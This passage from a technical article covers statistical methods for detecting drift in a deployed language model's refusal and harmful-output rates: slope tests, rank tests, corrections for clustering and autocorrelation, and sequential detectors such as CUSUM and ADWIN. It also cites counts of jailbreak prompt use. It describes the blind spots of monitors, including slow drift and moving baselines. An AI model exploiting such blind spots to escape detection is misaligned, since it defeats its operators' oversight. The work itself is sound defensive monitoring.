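Sampling more turns would help, but with a perfect judge the operator would need about 23,500 a day to detect a doubling from 20 to 40 per 100,000 within four weeks. Detecting a rise of 1.5 times, from 20 to 30, would take about 78,000 turns a day. OpenAI treats changes of at least that size after a model's release as the most important ones to predict.

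A regression line is no use for still rarer behaviours. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 28 days of the invented service's samples would contain one or two cases, too few to estimate a trend. A single case can still matter a great deal, because it shows that the model is capable of the behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that 100,000 samples have a 95% chance of including at least one case of anything that occurs at about 3 per 100,000.

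### Choosing the window

The smallest rise the test can detect over a whole window is roughly $9.7\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the smallest daily slope is roughly $9.7\sigma/n^{1.5}$. Doubling the window lets the test detect slopes nearly three times as gentle, but makes it slower to react to sudden changes. The last column of the table shows this slower reaction for the earlier jump from 200 to 265 refusals a day. The other columns assume 80% power.

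| Window (days) | Smallest rise in refusal rate over the window (points) | The same, as extra refusals each day | Smallest rise in harmful-output rate (per 100,000) | Chance of an alarm on the first day of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.44 | 7.4 | 45 | 74% |
| 14 | 0.34 | 2.6 | 34 | 52% |
| 28 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 25 | 31% |
| 56 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 18 | 18% |
| 84 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 15 | 14% |

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a different kind of monitor, tested on an image classifier. Short windows raised alarms sooner after abrupt changes, while long windows worked better for gradual ones.

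Under ideal conditions, a long window delays detection only modestly. Even the 84-day window has about a 70% chance of raising an alarm by the third day of the jump. The stronger argument against long windows is that the assumptions are less likely to hold over a longer period. Twelve weeks at a busy service will probably include a change of model and may include a change of judge.

The test will usually miss a drift that is much slower than the window. Suppose the refusal rate rises steadily from 2% to 2.5% over a year. Within any 28 days it rises by less than 0.04 percentage points, and the test raises an alarm on about 7% of days, compared with 5% if there were no drift. The 84-day window has a power of a little over half. Yet if the operator compares the last four weeks of the year with the first four, the difference is more than eleven standard errors. The sliding window misses the change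 because its baseline moves too, so each month's increase becomes part of the next month's baseline. An operator who uses this test should also keep a fixed reference period.

### Fitting counts instead of rates

Ordinary least squares gives every day equal weight, which is fine for the invented service because it samples 10,000 turns every day. If it sampled only 2,500 on Saturdays and Sundays, the standard errors of the weekend rates would double, and the standard error of a slope fitted over four weeks would be about 20% larger than if each day were weighted by its sample size.

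Weighted least squares avoids this by weighting each day by the inverse of its variance. Ingram and colleagues describe it as the typical choice for birth and death rates. When events are rare, however, estimating the variance from each day's own count causes two problems. On a day with no harmful turns, which the invented service has about once a week, the estimated variance is zero and the weight is infinite. Days with one harmful turn also get more weight than days with four, which pulls the line down. The operator can avoid both problems by calculating the weights from the fitted line or the average rate instead.

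A straight line can also go below zero. If the invented service had 0, 1, 0, 2, 3, 3 and 5 harmful turns on the seven days of a week, the least-squares line would start at −0.36 turns. Logistic regression rules this out by fitting a line to the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{R_t}{1-R_t} = \alpha + \beta t.$$

Logistic regression uses each day's count and sample size, so it sets the weights automatically and can handle days with a count of zero. Ingram and colleagues often prefer a linear model, as long as the fitted line stays between 0 and 1, because few people can interpret a change in log-odds. This is less of a problem for safety metrics, because at rates of 2% or below the odds are almost equal to the rate. $100(e^\beta - 1)$ is then very nearly the percentage by which the rate grows each day. For example, a rise from 2% to 2.25% over the window is growth of about 0.45% a day.

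Constant percentage growth may also describe harm better than constant absolute growth, for instance when a way around the safeguards spreads from user to user. But changing the model can't make up for having so few events. With an average of two harmful turns a day, logistic regression on 28 days of data reaches 80% power only if the rate grows about 3.5-fold, for example from 10 to 35 per 100,000, which is again a rise of 25 per 100,000.

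Ingram and colleagues also discuss the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which checks for a linear association between time and a yes-or-no outcome. Its result is generally close to that of a linear regression, but it doesn't give the size or direction of the trend, so it is of little use here.

### Ranks instead of rates

The Mann-Kendall test ignores the size of the changes. It takes every pair of days in the window, and scores +1 if the later day has the higher rate, −1 if it has the lower rate and 0 for a tie. The sum of the scores is $S$. If the days are independent and there is no trend or tie, $S$ averages zero and has the variance

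$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \frac{n(n-1)(2n+5)}{18}.$$

Because $S$ takes only whole values, the operator moves it one unit towards zero, then divides it by its standard deviation and compares the result with 1.96 as before. A 28-day window has 378 pairs and a standard deviation of 50.6 for $S$, so an alarm requires about 240 of the pairs to change in the same direction.

The companion estimate of the slope is the Theil-Sen slope, the median of the slopes of the lines through each pair of days:

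$$b_{\text{TS}} = \operatorname{median}\left\{\frac{y_j-y_i}{j-i} : i<j\right\}.$$

Hydrologists and climate scientists often use the two together. *Prevailing climatic trends and runoff response from Hindukush-Karakoram-Himalaya, upper Indus basin* (2015) gives the usual reasons: the test needs no particular distribution, does not require the trend to be linear, and is insensitive to outliers and missing values. Suppose the last day of the window at the invented service is an outlier, with 600 refusals instead of 200. With $\sigma$ taken from the sampling formula, that one day shifts the regression slope by nine standard errors. The same day can add at most 27 to $S$, about half a standard deviation.

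Mann-Kendall has slightly less power than the regression when the data are well behaved. If the refusal rate rises by 0.25 points over 28 days, Mann-Kendall raises an alarm in about 70% of windows, compared with 80% for the regression.

The Mann-Kendall test works less well for harmful outputs, because many days have equal counts. In a typical window at the invented service, around 70 of the 378 pairs are tied. *On Changes of Global Wet-bulb Temperature and Snowfall Regimes* (2019) corrects for ties by subtracting $\sum_i t_i(t_i-1)(2t_i+5)/18$ from the variance, where $t_i$ is the number of days in the $i$-th group of equal values. Here the correction reduces the standard deviation by only about 3%. Ties affect the Theil-Sen slope more. With no drift, it would be exactly zero in roughly five windows out of six, and it is a poor guide to the size of a small change.

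The test uses ranks but still requires independent observations, and it can still miss a change that reverses. *Changes in heat waves characteristics over Extremadura (SW Spain)* (2024) describes this difficulty with temperatures, where the second decade was sometimes cooler than the first. A refusal rate that climbs for two weeks and then falls for two would score close to zero.

For data with a regular cycle, Hirsch, Slack and Smith, in *Techniques of Trend Analysis for Monthly Water-Quality Data*, define a seasonal version that compares each month only with the same month in other years. The equivalent for a chat service is to compare Mondays with Mondays. In a 28-day window this leaves 42 pairs out of 378, so it makes more sense with a longer one. Regression has a cheaper remedy. The operator can combine the 28 days into four weekly rates and fit the line to those, which removes any fixed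 weekday pattern and increases the standard error of the slope by only 3%, provided $\sigma$ comes from the sampling formula. (Estimating $\sigma$ from the scatter of four points would be hopeless.)

With either method, an insignificant result may only mean that the data are too noisy. In an analysis by the Global Runoff Data Centre (GRDC) of 195 long series of yearly maximum river flows, the Mann-Kendall test found 27 strong increases and 31 decreases, and no significant change in the other 137 series. According to the analysis, a weak trend cannot be detected where natural variability is strong, even if the trend exists. The harmful-output rate at the invented service also varies too much for a weak trend to be detected.

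### Steps and bursts

Two weeks after the invented service jumps from 200 to 265 refusals a day, half of the 28-day window is at the old level and half is at the new one. The least-squares line through it climbs from about 185 to 280, which exaggerates the change. Extending the line another week would predict 304 refusals a day, although the count has been steady at 265 since the jump. After two more weeks, the last of the old days leaves the window, the expected slope returns to zero and the alarm stops, even though refusals are still a third higher than before the jump.

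A short burst can trigger a false alarm weeks after it ends. Suppose refusals rise by 100 a day for three days and then return to normal. At the end of the burst, the high days are at the right-hand edge of the window and the slope is about six standard errors above zero. As they move towards the middle, the slope shrinks, and for about a week there is usually no alarm. The slope then turns negative. Twenty-five days after the burst ended, the test shows a steep downward trend, even though refusals have been normal since the burst.

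Whether a burst sets off the alarm also depends on how the operator calculates $\sigma$. With the sampling formula, the single day of 600 refusals sets it off. If the operator instead estimates $\sigma$ from the scatter around the line, that day increases the scatter so much that the ratio is only about 1.7, below the threshold.

A straight-line fit can detect a change even when it describes the change poorly. Haulk and colleagues added artificial trends to experiments that had no real effect, and compared the straight-line test with one designed for any trend that never reverses. The second test fits the best non-decreasing sequence of daily values and measures how much closer it comes to the data than a constant does. For a step halfway through the two weeks, the straight-line test detected 85.1% of the trends and the second test 85.9%. For a rise that was steep at first and then levelled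 off, the rates were 41.2% and 45.2%. The straight-line test is probably good enough as an alarm, but the slope shouldn't go into an incident report without checking the chart.

The US Geological Survey lists the choice between a step and a gradual trend as the first decision in analysing stream water. Ingram and colleagues recommend checking for curvature before settling on a straight line, for example by adding a squared term for time. They also describe joinpoint regression, which fits several straight segments joined end to end. It suits a rate that begins to climb partway through the window. For a jump, the operator needs a model with a break in level, because joined segments can only approximate a jump with a steep slope.

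The scatter around the line is a check on the fit and its standard error. In the window with the jump in the middle, the scatter is about 0.22 percentage points, but sampling error alone should give about 0.15. Excess scatter means that a straight line is the wrong shape for the data or that the turns are not independent, and either problem makes the standard error from the sampling formula unreliable.

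### Whether anyone does this

No developer appears to have documented using a sliding-window slope test on the safety metrics of a deployed language model. Published work on safety rates uses other comparisons, such as OpenAI's comparison of rates between successive model releases. Sharma and colleagues come closer to a trend analysis. They plotted the 2025 rise in risky Claude conversations by month, with 95% intervals, from a sample of more than 500,000 conversations. They treat the gradual rise over several months as evidence that new models alone cannot explain it. A single fitted slope would not support that inference.

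Research on monitoring language models also tends to pair the sliding window with tests other than regression. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tracks quality measures through long dialogues, averages them over the last 20 turns, and passes the average to five standard change detectors, none of which fits a line.

Google's use of the slope test on YouTube is the best evidence that it can work routinely at scale, but the conditions there are easier. Each daily value is the difference between two groups of users on the same day, so the effects of weekends, holidays and news events, which reach both groups, largely cancel out. Haulk and colleagues also report that most trends they see at YouTube are smooth and close to linear over moderate periods. A refusal rate from production logs has no second group to subtract, so anything that changes the requests on a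 given day also affects the slope.

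## When observations are not independent

The calculations in the previous section treat 10,000 sampled turns as 10,000 separate pieces of evidence. Real logs usually contain less information than that. One refusal in a conversation makes another more likely, one customer's program can send the same request all day, and a news story can change what many users ask. A test that assumes the turns are independent usually underestimates how much a rate varies by chance, so it raises too many false alarms.

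### Turns from the same conversation or account

Suppose sampled turns come in clusters of $m$, such as conversations. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the correlation between the outcomes of two turns in the same cluster. If the overall refusal rate is $p$ and one turn is a refusal, the probability that another turn in its cluster is also a refusal is $p + \rho(1-p)$. When $p$ is 2% and $\rho$ is 0.2, this probability is about 22%.

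The number of refusals in a cluster has a variance made up of $m$ terms of $p(1-p)$, one for each turn, and $m(m-1)$ terms of $\rho\,p(1-p)$, one for each ordered pair of turns. The total is

$$m\,p(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which is the ratio of the actual variance to the variance if the turns were independent.

If clusters differ in size, $m$ has to be the average cluster size weighted by turns, which is $\sum m_i^2 / \sum m_i$. In the earlier example from the invented service, 90% of conversations had 2 turns and 10% had 18. The average conversation has 3.6 turns, but the average turn belongs to a conversation of 10. If the operator sampled whole conversations until it had 10,000 turns, the design effect at $\rho = 0.2$ would be $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$. The standard deviation of the daily refusal rate would rise from 0.14 to 0.23 percentage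 points, the same as for a sample of about 3,600 independent turns.

Sampling single turns from all traffic largely avoids the dependence between turns in the same conversation. If the hypothetical service handles 10 million turns a day, the sample includes one in a thousand and rarely contains two from the same conversation, so the design effect is about 1.002.

Clustering from a busy account is harder to avoid. Suppose a customer's script sends 200,000 near-identical requests a day, or 2% of the traffic. About 200 of them are in the sample, and the size-weighted average cluster is about 5 turns even if every other turn comes from a different user. With $\rho = 0.5$, this one customer triples the variance.

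A much smaller account can distort the count of harmful outputs. Someone who sends 10,000 requests a day for disallowed material supplies about ten of that day's sampled turns. If half of those attempts succeed, the day's count of harmful turns rises from about 2 to 7, which sets off the alarm at six described earlier. The increase may deserve a response, but it isn't evidence that the model has changed.

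Public logs give some idea of how similar neighbouring turns are. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) studied 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected mostly from a website where people compare chatbots. When a word list flagged a user's message as hostile or coercive, the odds that it also flagged the next one were 26.6 times as high as after an unflagged message. For harassment labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier, the odds were 44.6 times as high. If the chance of a flag is 1% after an unflagged message, an odds ratio of 26.6 makes it 21% after a flagged one, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between neighbours.

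Those figures describe users' messages, not the model's responses. An audit also found that only about 40% of the word list's flags were correct, so some of the resemblance may come from the word list repeating its own mistakes. The judge at the invented service could also repeat its mistakes, since turns from one conversation share most of their context.

### How much comes from a few users

WildChat is a public log of conversations with free chatbots hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It includes a scrambled version of each user's internet address, so researchers can roughly group conversations by user. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) removed 3,099 addresses from a version with about 3.2 million conversations because each had too many conversations, countries or languages to belong to one person. These were 0.17% of the addresses but accounted for 21% of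 the conversations. Some probably belonged to shared networks.

Hicke and Tomlinson also looked for templates, which they defined as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. Templates made up 39% of the dataset. The most common one, which set up a chatbot for a group playing the game Blockman Go, appeared in 200,698 conversations. Nine of the ten most common templates arrived in sudden spikes, so a single template could dominate the logs for a short period and then disappear.

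WildChat probably overstates this concentration for a mainstream assistant. Hicke and Tomlinson compared it with Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat users most resembled Copilot's most active users. But activity on Copilot was also very uneven, and individual users' habits changed little over six months. The same busy users therefore return with similar requests, so samples from different days are correlated.

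There is less evidence about harmful requests. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which first released the dataset, counted uses of seven jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that circulated online. The most common, Narotica, appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, an average of about 18 uses each. Together, the seven prompts appeared 9,845 times and came from at most 1,297 users, about 0.6% of the addresses in the log.

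However, these prompts produced only about 3% of all the responses that the toxicity classifiers flagged. Some kinds of harmful request are therefore highly concentrated, but these prompts don't show how concentrated the rest are. Nobody appears to have published what share of a deployed assistant's harmful outputs goes to, say, its most active 1% of users. An operator with account identifiers could calculate this from its own logs.

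Messages from unconnected users can also be dependent when those users send the same popular jailbreak. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, 37.4% of the flagged messages were exact copies of earlier ones. Zeng and colleagues found 6,403 messages flagged as jailbreaks but only 2,199 distinct texts. The dataset has no user identifiers, so they could not tell how many people sent the messages.

### Shocks that reach everyone

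Some events affect the whole day's traffic. For example, a drug recall might send thousands of people to the assistant with medical questions, or a jailbreak might spread on social media. Removing repeated users from the sample doesn't make the observations independent, because these events also affect first-time users.

Suppose the true refusal rate varies from day to day around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\tau$. The variance of the measured rate from $N$ turns is then approximately

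$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \tau^2.$$

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second term doesn't depend on $N$ at all.

For the invented service, we assume $\tau = 0.2$ percentage points. Changes in the request mix could easily produce a value this large. With the refusal rates given earlier, this would happen if the share of questions about medicine, law and security varied around its usual 9% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the share of everyday requests changed by the opposite amount. The table shows how little a larger sample then helps. All figures except the sample size are in percentage points, and the last two columns assume a 28-day window and 80% power, as before.

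| Sampled turns a day | Standard deviation without shocks | Standard deviation with shocks | Smallest detectable rise without shocks | Smallest detectable rise with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.35 |

Shared shocks can have a large total effect even when the correlation between any two turns is tiny. If we treat the whole day as one cluster of 10,000 turns, $\tau = 0.2$ corresponds to an intraclass correlation of only 0.0002, but the design effect is still about 3 because there are so many pairs of turns.

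The harmful-output rate is less sensitive to ordinary shocks. If it also varied by a tenth of its average, $\tau$ would be 2 per 100,000, while sampling error at 10,000 turns a day is 14 per 100,000. But a single $\tau$ describes a spreading jailbreak poorly, because the jailbreak has no effect on most days and then raises the rate to several times its usual level.

If the operator uses the sampling formula and ignores the shocks, the slope test on refusals raises a false alarm in about 26% of windows instead of 5%. Estimating $\sigma$ from the scatter of the daily rates around the line solves this, provided each day's shock is independent of the last.

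Industrial quality control has a similar remedy. A control chart plots a rate with limits, usually three standard deviations on either side of its average. For the invented service, the sampling formula gives limits of 158 and 242 refusals, but with the shocks, about one ordinary day in 12 would fall outside them. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes a version that David Laney designed for very large samples. His chart converts each day's rate into a number of sampling standard deviations from the average, measures the typical difference between consecutive days, and widens the limits to match. The invented service's limits would widen to about 127 and 273 refusals.

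Laney's chart multiplies the sampling error by a constant, while the formula above adds a separate variance. *Closing the gap in implementation of HIV clinical guidelines*, which compares health facilities, used the multiplicative approach and checked it against the additive one. An operator can use either approach if the sample size is fixed. But if the invented service grew from 10,000 to a million turns a day and kept its old multiplier of 1.74, its limits would be about eight times too narrow.

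### When one day's shock carries over

A news story can last for several days, which makes each day's rate resemble the previous one. In the simplest model of this autocorrelation, an AR(1) process, each day's deviation from the true rate or trend is a fraction $\phi$ of the previous day's deviation plus fresh noise. The correlation between deviations $k$ days apart is then $\phi^k$.

To see what this does to an average of $n$ days, add up the correlations between every pair:

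$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\phi^k\right].$$

In a long series, $k/n$ is negligible for all the lags that matter, and the sum approaches $\phi/(1-\phi)$. The factor in brackets becomes

$$1 + \frac{2\phi}{1-\phi} = \frac{1+\phi}{1-\phi}.$$

The variance of a regression slope grows by the same factor in a long window, because neighbouring days have almost the same weight in the slope formula. At $\phi = 0.5$ the factor is 3, so the true standard error is 1.73 times the one in the formula. A threshold of 1.96 is then really a threshold of 1.13, and chance alone crosses it about 26% of the time. The effect is somewhat smaller in a 28-day window:

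| Autocorrelation $\phi$ | Variance inflation, long window | False alarms, long window | Variance inflation, 28 days | False alarms, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 11% | 1.4 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 26% | 2.6 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 9 | 51% | 5.1 | 39% |

These figures assume that the operator knows the true standard deviation of a day's rate. Using ranks does not protect a test from autocorrelation. Yue, Pilon and colleagues (2002), in *The influence of autocorrelation on the ability to detect trend*, simulated 1,000 series without a trend for each combination of autocorrelation and length. The Mann-Kendall test's false rejection rate rose steadily with $\phi$ and was about the same for series of 150 values as for series of 20.

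Sampling noise can make autocorrelation look weaker than it is. If the invented service's shocks have $\phi = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.2$, independent sampling error in each measurement reduces the correlation between consecutive measured rates to about 0.34. Putting 0.34 into the AR(1) formula gives a variance inflation of 2.0, but the correct figure is 2.3, because the shocks last longer than an AR(1) correlation of 0.34 would imply.

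Dependence between days can also make a slope test too conservative. If the same users are in every day's sample and behave the same way, they shift the level of the whole series without changing its slope. If half of each day's variance comes from such users, the ordinary standard error of the slope is 41% too large. This may partly explain why ordinary standard errors were too large in Google's YouTube experiments.

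### Corrections within a day

The operator can sample one turn per user, which removes clusters of turns from the same account. But this gives a person who sends two messages the same influence as a script that sends 200,000, so it measures the average rate across users instead of the rate per turn. Weighting each turn by its user's total traffic restores the rate per turn, but then the script's single sampled turn counts for 2% of the result. It is more practical to report the largest automated accounts separately and sample everyone else as usual.

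Another option is to keep all the turns and calculate a cluster-robust standard error. The operator subtracts the day's average from each outcome, adds up the differences for each user, squares these totals and sums them:

$$\operatorname{SE}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(Y_i-\hat p)\Big)^2}.$$

Here $g$ runs over the users and $Y_i$ is 1 for a refusal. The method needs no estimate of $\rho$, but it requires many users, none of whom dominates the sample. If the script's 200 sampled turns include 100 refusals on Monday and none on Tuesday, the standard error would be almost one percentage point on Monday and about 0.14 points on Tuesday. Neither figure helps much in predicting how the script will behave on Wednesday.

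Clustering by user can't account for shocks that affect all users on the same day. Everyone in Monday's sample experienced Monday's shock, so that sample has no information about how much days differ, and measuring that difference requires comparing many days.

### Corrections between days

The Newey-West method keeps the ordinary slope but adds estimated correlations between nearby days to its variance, with less weight on longer lags. For 28 days of data, a common rule is to use three lags. At $\phi = 0.5$, the test would have a false-alarm rate of about 9% even if the operator knew those correlations exactly. In practice the estimates tend to be too low. When the true lag-1 correlation is 0.5, the estimate after fitting a line to 28 days averages about 0.35.

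Medical researchers face the same difficulty with interrupted time series, which they use to see whether an outcome changed after an event such as a new law. *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series* tested several methods on simulated data and found that their 95% confidence intervals generally contained the true change less than 95% of the time. Restricted maximum likelihood, which estimates the autocorrelation along with the noise, did best overall. With fewer than 12 points, ordinary least squares did better than any of the methods that correct for autocorrelation, even when autocorrelation was strong.

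*In praise of Prais‐Winsten* recommends another method, which estimates the autocorrelation and then refits the line to allow for it. This method came closest to the intended coverage in small samples but still fell short. The methods gave similar results once the series had more than 100 points, or more than three months of data for a daily safety metric.

A block bootstrap estimates the standard error by simulation. The operator fits a line, cuts the residuals (the deviations from the line) into blocks of consecutive days, and builds artificial series by drawing blocks at random. This preserves correlations within each block but not between blocks. Week-long blocks would preserve most of the correlation at $\phi = 0.5$, but a 28-day window contains only four, too few to show how much the slope varies.

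Prewhitening removes the autocorrelation before the test by subtracting part of the previous day's value:

$$y'_t = y_t - r\,y_{t-1},$$

where $r$ is the estimated lag-1 correlation. If the rate has a trend with slope $\beta$, the new series has a slope of only $\beta(1-r)$, so $r = 0.5$ halves it. The noise shrinks as well. With the right $r$ and a long series, the test therefore remains about as powerful as it should be, and dividing the new slope by $1-r$ recovers the original.

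Prewhitening makes a real trend harder to detect because the trend also makes neighbouring days look alike, which inflates $r$. Suppose the invented service's daily errors are independent and its refusal rate rises by 0.25 points over 28 days. On average, $r$ will be nearly 0.2 even though there is no autocorrelation to remove. Prewhitening then removes part of the trend, and the chance of an alarm falls from 80% to roughly 60%. In simulated series of 100 values, Yue and colleagues also found that the average slope after prewhitening was too small, especially when the trend or the autocorrelation was strong.

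They proposed estimating the trend and subtracting it, prewhitening what remains, adding the trend back and then running the Mann-Kendall test. Removing the trend first gave nearly correct estimates of the autocorrelation. But prewhitening reduces the noise, while the estimated slope that is added back keeps its full uncertainty. In a long series with $\phi = 0.5$ and no real trend, this would cause false alarms about 33% of the time, compared with 26% for no correction. *Variance Correction Prewhitening Method for Trend Detection in Autocorrelated Data* adjusts both variances and reports a better balance between false alarms and power.

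Two other corrections leave the data alone and increase the variance of the Mann-Kendall statistic $S$. Khaled Hamed and Ramachandra Rao's version (1998) multiplies it by

$$1+\frac{2}{n(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)(n-k-1)(n-k-2)\,r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the correlation between the ranks of days $k$ apart. Hamed and Rao recommended including only statistically significant correlations. In a 28-day window, that means values beyond about 0.37, so the correction often does nothing about moderate autocorrelation. Yue and colleagues found that it left false rejections well above 5% in series of 20 and 50 values. With 150 values, they were slightly below 5% unless the autocorrelation was very strong.

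Sheng Yue and ChunYuan Wang's correction (2004) uses the factor derived above for an average, with correlations estimated from the data instead of the ranks. In simulations with 60 and 90 values, it keeps false alarms close to 5%, but a real trend inflates the estimated correlations and makes the test less powerful. Removing the trend before estimating the correlations restores power, but at an autocorrelation of 0.6 this also raises false alarms to more than twice the intended rate.

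None of these methods can estimate autocorrelation well from four weeks of data. An operator with a longer history can calculate the slope in many past 28-day windows and use the standard deviation of those slopes as the standard error. This standard error accounts for shocks and autocorrelation without a model of either. However, a year contains only 13 non-overlapping windows, enough to estimate the standard error to within about 20%, and the method works only if the past year was free of drift and resembled the present.

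### Treating the whole interaction as the unit

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that statisticians should stop treating prompts and responses as isolated pairs. Xie represents each interaction as the model's input, its response, and any later feedback from the user, a tool or the environment. The distribution of each response depends on the current prompt and the whole preceding history, which also influences what the user asks next.

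A user who receives a refusal may rephrase the request, so the second prompt exists only because of the first response. This dependence rules out exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the observations would make no statistical difference. Many standard guarantees rely on this assumption, and Xie wants methods whose guarantees hold for a stream of dependent interactions. The operator would calculate a score from each interaction and its history, then look for a change in how that score behaves given the past.

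At the invented service, the score could be the difference between the outcome and the prediction based on the history. With the 2% refusal rate and correlation of 0.2 from earlier, the chance of a refusal is about 22% after another refusal and 1.6% after an answer. A refusal therefore gets a smaller score when it follows another refusal than when it follows an answer. If the predictions are right, the scores average zero whatever came before and are uncorrelated with each other, even though the refusals are correlated.

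Xie's article is a discussion piece without experiments, so it doesn't show how well anyone could make such predictions for a real service. If the prediction model kept learning from recent logs, it would also learn any drift, and the drift would go undetected. The operator would therefore have to freeze the model during the baseline period. A service also runs millions of conversations at the same time. Keeping a separate history for each one accounts for the links between its turns, but a news story still affects all the conversations on the same day, so the operator still has to estimate $\tau$ from the differences between days.

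## Watching continuously without constant false alarms

The slope test's 5% false-alarm rate applies only to a single window. Suppose the refusal rate at the invented service never drifts, and the operator tests its slope at the end of each 28-day window. The chance that none of the 13 independent tests in a year raises a false alarm is $0.95^{13}$, or 51%, so the chance of at least one is 49%. With daily tests on overlapping windows, the chance of at least one is well over 95%. The slope then exceeds the threshold on about 18 days a year, usually in a few episodes of several days each.

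Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrated the effect with simulated yes-or-no outcomes. They calculated a lower bound on the average that was designed to be wrong 10% of the time. It was wrong that often when they calculated it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as each sample grew to 1,000 outcomes, the share of samples in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

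The operator could divide the 5% among all the year's tests. With 365 tests, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.81 standard errors, and the smallest increase in the refusal rate that the test detects with 80% power rises from 0.25 to 0.41 percentage points. This correction is stricter than necessary because consecutive windows share 27 of their 28 days, so the tests are far from independent. Podkopaev and Ramdas similarly found that corrections that spread the error over an unlimited number of tests gave valid bounds, but much looser ones than methods designed for continuous use.

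### Two kinds of guarantee

Some detectors limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 5%. Others will eventually raise one, and the operator chooses the average run length, which is the expected time until the first false alarm. If false alarms are equally likely at any time, a detector with an average run length of one year has a 63% chance of raising one within the first year.

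Limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm suits monitoring that has a definite end and an expensive response to alarms, such as the first month of a new model, when an alarm would make the company withdraw it. A target run length is usually better for a dashboard that runs for years, because an engineer can check an occasional false alarm. The stricter guarantee also makes later changes slower to detect, with a delay that typically grows with the logarithm of the time at which the change happens, as Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo show in a paper discussed below.

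The two kinds of detector also need different measures of speed. A detector of the stricter kind may never raise an alarm, which would make its average delay infinite. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) therefore uses a bound on the delay that holds with high probability.

### CUSUM, Page-Hinkley and ADWIN

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, looks for a change from a known rate $p_0$ to a specified higher rate $p_1$. Let $Z_t$ be 1 if turn $t$ is harmful and 0 otherwise. Starting from $S_0=0$, the operator updates a score after every turn:

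$$S_t = \max\left\{0,\; S_{t-1} + Z_t\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-Z_t)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right\}.$$

The alarm goes off when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. For a change from 20 to 40 harmful turns per 100,000, each harmful turn adds 0.69 and each harmless one subtracts 0.0002. On an ordinary day at the invented service, two harmful turns add about 1.4 and the harmless ones subtract 2, so the score keeps returning to zero. After the rate doubles, the score climbs by about 0.8 a day.

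The table compares CUSUM with the earlier rule, which raises an alarm when a single day has at least six or eight harmful turns. The comparison assumes that turns are independent, that the judge makes no errors, and that CUSUM is at zero when the rate doubles.

| Detector | Average run length | Average delay after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Six harmful turns in a day | 60 days | 4.7 days |
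| CUSUM, $h=3.5$ | 60 days | 3.6 days |
| Eight harmful turns in a day | 2.5 years | 20 days |
| CUSUM, $h=6.1$ | 2.5 years | 7 days |

CUSUM helps most when false alarms have to be rare, because it can combine evidence from several slightly bad days. If both rates are known and the turns are independent, no detector with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case average delay. This guarantee doesn't hold when turns are dependent, and a few related turns can trigger an alarm. Six successful attempts by one user within a few minutes add 4.2 to the score, enough to cross the threshold of 3.5 from zero.

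The Page-Hinkley test replaces the known rate with the average of all the data so far. It can use daily values $x_t$:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (x_t-\bar x_t-d), \qquad \text{alarm if } m_t-\min_{i\le t}m_i > h.$$

Here $\bar x_t$ is the running average and $d$ is a tolerance that keeps small deviations from accumulating. The test assumes independent values with a constant mean before the change. It has no false-alarm guarantee, so the operator must find $h$ by simulation or from old logs. For daily refusals at the invented service, $d=10$ and $h=50$ give an average run length of a little over two years once the running average has settled. A jump from 200 to 265 refusals would usually set off the alarm within two days.

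Like the sliding window, the test detects a gradual rise slowly because its baseline also moves. If refusals climb from 200 to 250 a day over a year and the test starts when the climb does, the gap between the daily count and the running average takes about five months to exceed the tolerance.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses its own window length. Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. After each new value:

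1. Add the value to the window.
2. Consider the ways of splitting the window into an older part with $n_0$ values and a newer part with $n_1$.
3. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than $\varepsilon$, signal a change and drop the oldest values.
4. Repeat until no split shows such a difference.

The simplest version of the threshold is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}.$$

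ADWIN needs neither $p_0$ nor $p_1$, but the values must be independent and lie between 0 and 1. If the rate has been constant, the chance of a false signal at any one step is at most $\delta$, but false alarms can still accumulate over millions of turns.

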